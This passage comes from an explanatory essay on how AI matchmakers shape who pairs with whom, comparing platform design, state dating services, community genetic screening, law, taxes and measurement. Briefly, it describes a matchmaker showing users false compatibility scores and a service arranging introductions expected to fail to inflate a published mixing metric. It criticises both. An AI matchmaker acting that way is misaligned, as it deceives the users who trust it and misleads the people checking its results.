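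Matchmaking would be harder because people compete for partners and can turn each other down. Users would also have a reason to exaggerate their losses if they learned that people below the floor got extra weight.

The floors protect people's welfare and don't directly control patterns such as household inequality, but the method can handle any limit on a weighted sum of the entries in ψ. If "same social class" is one of the features, a company could therefore cap how strongly its software favours same-class introductions, though it would have to choose the level of the cap itself.

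### Could competition undo the steering?

A matchmaker that reduces a user's chances of finding a match in order to benefit society might lose that user to a competitor that doesn't. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result. In its model, AI companies can treat each user differently. No company needs to share any user's goals, but for each user, some mixture of the companies' differing interests must match what that user wants. Competition then gives every user nearly the best help available.

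Suppose one company prefers that Ruth date men who live nearby, and another prefers that she date men who share her interests. If she cares about both, each company has to offer her more of what she wants so that she doesn't choose the other.

But dating fits the model badly. Collina and colleagues assume that users can compare the companies' systems, but Ruth may see only one man every few weeks. They also assume that a user's welfare doesn't depend on what other users do. This leaves out rivals for the same partner, and therefore many of the effects that might justify steering. Competition between companies probably limits steering that users notice and dislike, but even a market of faithful matchmakers may not produce a good overall pattern.

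### What platforms can change

Dating companies see who gets introduced to whom and who replies, and they control filters and rankings. *Debiasing Desire* (Hutson, Taft and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 25 popular dating apps and found that 17 let users filter others by ethnicity. It argued that such design choices can reinforce bias, and that companies could instead encourage users to look past race. One of its examples was 9Monsters, a Japanese app for gay men that gives users categories other than race by sorting them into nine types of imaginary monster. The paper didn't include an experiment, so it doesn't show whether such categories change whom people date.

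In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, the gay dating apps Grindr and Scruff announced that they would remove their ethnicity filters. Neither seems to have published data on how matches changed. Users could still reject people based on their photographs, and a ranking algorithm that learns from replies could partly reproduce the filter's effect.

Hinge kept its race filter, arguing that without it, members of minorities would have to search through a majority they weren't looking for. The survey evidence on American daters gives this some support, since race filters mattered most in sparsely populated areas.

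A gentler option is to favour mixed introductions only to break ties. Suppose 75% of a service's introductions are within a social group, and in one case in five the software rates the two best candidates equally but only one of them belongs to the user's group. If the service has been choosing between them at random, always choosing the candidate from outside the group lowers the within-group share from 75% to 65%.

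Compatibility scores also influence people. In 2014 OkCupid disclosed that it had told some pairs with a score of 30% that they scored 90%, and that these pairs had sent each other more messages as a result. A service could use false scores to promote mixed couples, but it would be deceiving the people who trusted it.

### States as matchmakers

Governments have arranged introductions with population-wide goals since long before AI matchmakers.

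| | Social Development Unit, Singapore | FirstDate, Singapore | Tokyo Enmusubi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started | 1984 | September 2026 | September 2024 |
| Aim | More marriages among graduates | Test whether fewer introductions get more thought | More marriages and births |
| Who can join | Single graduates | Unmarried public officers aged 21 to 45 | Unmarried adults who live, work or study in Tokyo |
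| Checks | Degree | National digital identity | Identity, income and single status, plus an interview |
| Method | Dinners, dances and trips | One match per round | AI recommendations based on values |

The Social Development Unit grew out of a eugenic argument. In a speech in August 1983, Prime Minister Lee Kuan Yew complained that graduate men were marrying less educated women and leaving graduate women single. He believed intelligence was about 80% inherited and warned that Singapore would run short of talent if its most educated women had few children. *GovTech launches dating pilot to match public officers* (Ang, 2026) also reports that he linked the number of single graduate women to the country's future talent pool.

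Other measures in 1984 followed the same reasoning. The government gave priority in school admissions to the children of graduate mothers who had three or more. Poor mothers with little schooling could get S$10,000 towards a home if they agreed to sterilisation after one or two children. The school priority was so unpopular that the government dropped it the following year.

Lee underrated the effect of upbringing and confused who marries whom with who has more children. Only differences in how many children people have change the average of an inherited trait. The unit aimed to get graduates to marry each other, a pattern that AI matchmakers might now strengthen by accident. A government that can reduce this kind of sorting could also choose to increase it.

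FirstDate has a much more modest purpose. It began as a project at a staff competition run by GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. *Govt staff dating pilot* (Ang, 2026) reports that no other agency commissioned it and that GovTech had not decided whether to extend it beyond the pilot. GovTech first limited it to people aged 21 to 35, then raised the upper limit to 45 for the round that opened on October 20 (Ang, *FirstDate dating pilot by GovTech raises age limit to 45*, 2026).

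*How Singapore’s government-run dating service works* (Kai, 2026) reports that users answer more than 30 questions. The Gale-Shapley procedure then gives each user at most one match per round. Matched users see each other's profiles and a compatibility score, but no photographs, and have three days to accept. The service shares contact details only if both accept, and it never matches people from the same agency.

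The procedure produces stable matches only for the rankings it receives, which FirstDate infers from the questionnaire. In its public description, quoted by the economist Alvin Roth in *First Date* (2026), GovTech does not mention whether men or women propose, though this can decide which side does better. Kenneth Tan, a psychologist interviewed by Ang, thought such a platform could realistically do no more than screen out obvious mismatches and help plausible couples meet.

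FirstDate could weaken some kinds of sorting and strengthen others. It shows no photographs, so users can't accept or reject matches based on looks, and it only matches people from different agencies. But everyone in the pool works for the state, and users can name religion as a dealbreaker, which also separates people by ethnicity because nearly all Malays in Singapore are Muslim.

No results from FirstDate were available in October. The Aphrodite Project, a student-founded service that uses the same procedure, gives a rough idea of what to expect. It has matched more than 107,000 people since 2019, and about two in five met their match in person, but it has recorded only 14 engagements and marriages. Many users were students, and some couples probably never reported back.

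Tokyo's service is larger and openly aims to raise the birth rate. A two-year membership costs 11,000 yen (about $76 at launch), according to SoraNews24's *Tokyo government's official AI-powered dating app Tokyo Enmusubi has officially launched* (2024). ARY News' *AI helps hundreds of Japanese wedding* (2026) reports that by June 30, 2026, about 36,000 people had applied, 16,000 were registered members and 265 couples had married. The number of marriages had reached 337 by the end of September, according to News On Japan's *Tokyo Spends Big on Matchmaking*.

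About 4% of the roughly 17,000 people who had registered have married through the service, assuming both partners in each couple were members. That is a respectable start, but Tokyo has more than 70,000 marriages a year, so the service accounts for at most about one in 400. It also can't explain much of the city's recent rise in births, despite the headline of Sim (2026), *Tokyo reverses baby bust with AI matchmaking and generous subsidies*. Even one baby for each of the 265 couples would have made up only 0.3% of Tokyo's 85,064 births in 2025.

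The published totals don't show how similar the partners are. Proof of income protects members from fraud, but if they can see each other's incomes, it also makes income a more reliable basis for choosing a partner. The fee and the interview probably also select for people with steadier lives.

An elected government has a better claim than a company to pursue a goal for the whole population, but that claim depends on public consent. In a YouGov survey reported in CNA's *About a third of Singaporean singles likely to use GovTech dating platform* (2026), fewer than half of Singaporeans (44%) supported government-backed matchmaking. Even people who support helping singles may not support a target for who should marry whom.

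### A community that agreed on the goal

Dor Yeshorim shows how a community can change who marries whom with very little interference. Rabbi Joseph Ekstein, who had lost four children to Tay-Sachs disease, founded the organisation in Brooklyn in 1983. Tay-Sachs destroys the nervous system and usually kills in early childhood. A child develops it only by inheriting a faulty copy of the same gene from each parent, and the parents are healthy carriers.

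Young Orthodox Jews give a blood sample, often at school, and receive a number instead of a result. When two of them consider marriage, they submit both numbers. The organisation tells them whether they are compatible, meaning that they don't both carry a faulty copy of the same gene. Most people never learn whether they are carriers, which protects them from stigma.

About one in 30 Ashkenazi Jews carries the gene for Tay-Sachs. If people paired at random, both partners would be carriers in one couple in 900, and each of their children would have a one in four chance of the disease. Keeping these carriers from pairing with each other prevents nearly every case. The gene doesn't disappear, because carriers marry non-carriers and pass it on to half their children on average.

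Some people object that the organisation withholds medical information from the people it tests. Taking part isn't always a free choice, since families may refuse to consider a match without the test. Even so, the programme has a far stronger justification than a policy of mixing social classes would. Nearly everyone involved shares its goal, and the couples it separates avoid a tragedy, whereas a lawyer who gives up a match with another lawyer to reduce inequality gets no such benefit.

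### What the law reaches

Anti-discrimination law generally governs businesses and employers, not people choosing a partner. If Ruth turns Sam down because he is Black, he can't sue her in the United States or the European Union. In the closest American case, a federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the Fair Housing Act doesn't cover the choice of a roommate, partly because of the constitutional protection for intimate relationships. Roommates.com could therefore ask users about their sex and sexual orientation and use the answers to match them.

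Discrimination law can apply to how a dating company treats its own customers. After a gay man complained that eHarmony offered only heterosexual matches, the company settled with New Jersey in 2008 and agreed to launch a same-sex service. In 2018 a California appeals court let a lawsuit proceed against Tinder for charging people over 30 more for a subscription. Those cases concerned access and price, and it is much less clear whether a company breaks the law when its ranking system, trained on users' replies, shows Black men to fewer women.

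An American government service that used race to match people would face a constitutional challenge, even if its purpose were to increase mixing, because courts apply their strictest test to racial classifications. A service that mixed people by income or neighbourhood would be easier to defend in court.

European Union rules apply to dating services mainly through transparency and data protection requirements. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms have to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, but small companies are exempt. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU also have to assess risks to society, including discrimination, but no dating app had reported that many users by 2025. A matchmaker that shows each profile to one chosen person might not count as an online platform, because the definition requires sharing information with the public.

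The EU's AI Act bans software that infers a person's race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, which can include the voice. A matchmaker that guessed Ruth's race from her accent could therefore break the law. The ban wouldn't cover a guess based on her neighbourhood, although data-protection law restricts the use of inferred race and usually requires explicit consent. The Act doesn't list matchmaking as a high-risk use, but software that reads emotions from laughter and intonation, as Known's interviewer might, can count as high-risk.

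These rules can stop a company from excluding customers or exploiting sensitive data, but none of them limits how much sorting its introductions may produce.

### Taxes and schools

A government can reduce inequality in household income without changing who gets introduced to whom. In the earlier example, lawyers married lawyers and shop assistants married shop assistants, so half the households had $200,000 and half had $80,000. Suppose the government takes 25% of every household's income and shares the money equally. Each household gets $35,000 back, which leaves the lawyers with $185,000 and the shop assistants with $95,000. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.21 to 0.16, the same as random pairing would have produced without the tax.

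Offsetting the effect of AI matchmakers would take a much smaller tax. They might eventually raise the American Gini coefficient by 0.002, from about 0.430, by a rough estimate. An extra tax of about 0.5% of household income, with the proceeds again shared equally, would cancel this. For the larger estimate of 0.005, the tax would be a little over 1%. These calculations assume that people keep earning the same amount, which is reasonable for such a small tax but less so for one of 25%.

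Germany mildly rewards marriage across incomes by letting married couples pay tax as if each partner earned half their joint income. With progressive rates, this saves money only for couples with unequal earnings. But it also taxes the lower earner's extra pay more heavily, which discourages many wives from working more.

Schools can offset some of the effect on the next generation. In the simple model of inheritance, persistence is *b*(1 + *r*)/2. If the correlation between partners, *r*, rose from 0.50 to 0.52, better schooling for poor children would cancel the effect if it lowered *b* from 0.600 to 0.592.

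But money can't make up for every effect of sorting. A cash transfer doesn't give a shop assistant's child a parent who knows how to apply to a university, and it doesn't help Sam if women rarely see his profile because he is Black. Redistribution also needs political support, which might weaken if rich and poor families seldom mix.

### Comparing the options

| Option | What the actor sees | What it can change | Main cost to users | Basis for acting |
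|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users widen their searches | Their own introductions | Their own introductions | Time | Their own choice |
| Developers correct biased models | The model's answers | Defaults on many services | Little, if they correct real errors | Responsibility for their product |
| Platforms change filters or rankings | Introductions and replies | Who meets whom | Harder searches for some minorities | Users' informed consent |
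| Governments run a service | Members' records and marriages | Who joins and who meets | Privacy and fees | A public mandate |
| Communities screen couples | Test results | A few high-risk matches | Occasionally losing a partner | A shared goal |
| Regulators enforce the law | Complaints and company records | Access, price and use of data | Little | Legislation |
| Governments tax and transfer | Household incomes | Incomes after tax | Higher taxes for some | A public mandate |
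| Researchers measure and publish | Who pairs with whom | Nothing directly | Some privacy | Public interest, with safeguards |

Measuring sorting is the only option that changes nobody's matches or income, and people who disagree about how much sorting is too much can still agree to measure it. A platform could publish the ratio of same-education pairs to the number expected from random pairing at each stage, from introductions to first dates to known marriages. If the ratio is 1.2 for introductions and 1.8 for couples who stay together, most of the sorting comes from users. If it is already 1.8 for introductions, the software is responsible for much more of the sorting, although it may be following what users asked for.

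Small services have too few couples to answer the question alone. Suppose 44% of ordinary newlyweds have the same level of education, compared with 48% of those who met through an AI matchmaker. A study would need about 2,400 couples in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An estimate from Tokyo's 337 marriages would be accurate only to within about 5 percentage points.

National surveys could cheaply collect the missing data on how couples met. The American Community Survey, for example, records who marries whom but not how they were introduced. One extra question, asking whether a person, a website or an AI program had introduced the couple, would let researchers directly compare the couples formed in each way. To find out whom these people would have married otherwise, a platform would have to assign users at random to different matching rules and follow them for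 years.

Publishing the figures could also lead a service to arrange more mixed introductions that it expected to fail, in order to improve its score for mixing. Reporting marriages as well as introductions would make this harder to hide. Data on race and sexual orientation need strong protection, because a leak could endanger some users. An independent statistics office could hold the records and publish only totals for large groups.
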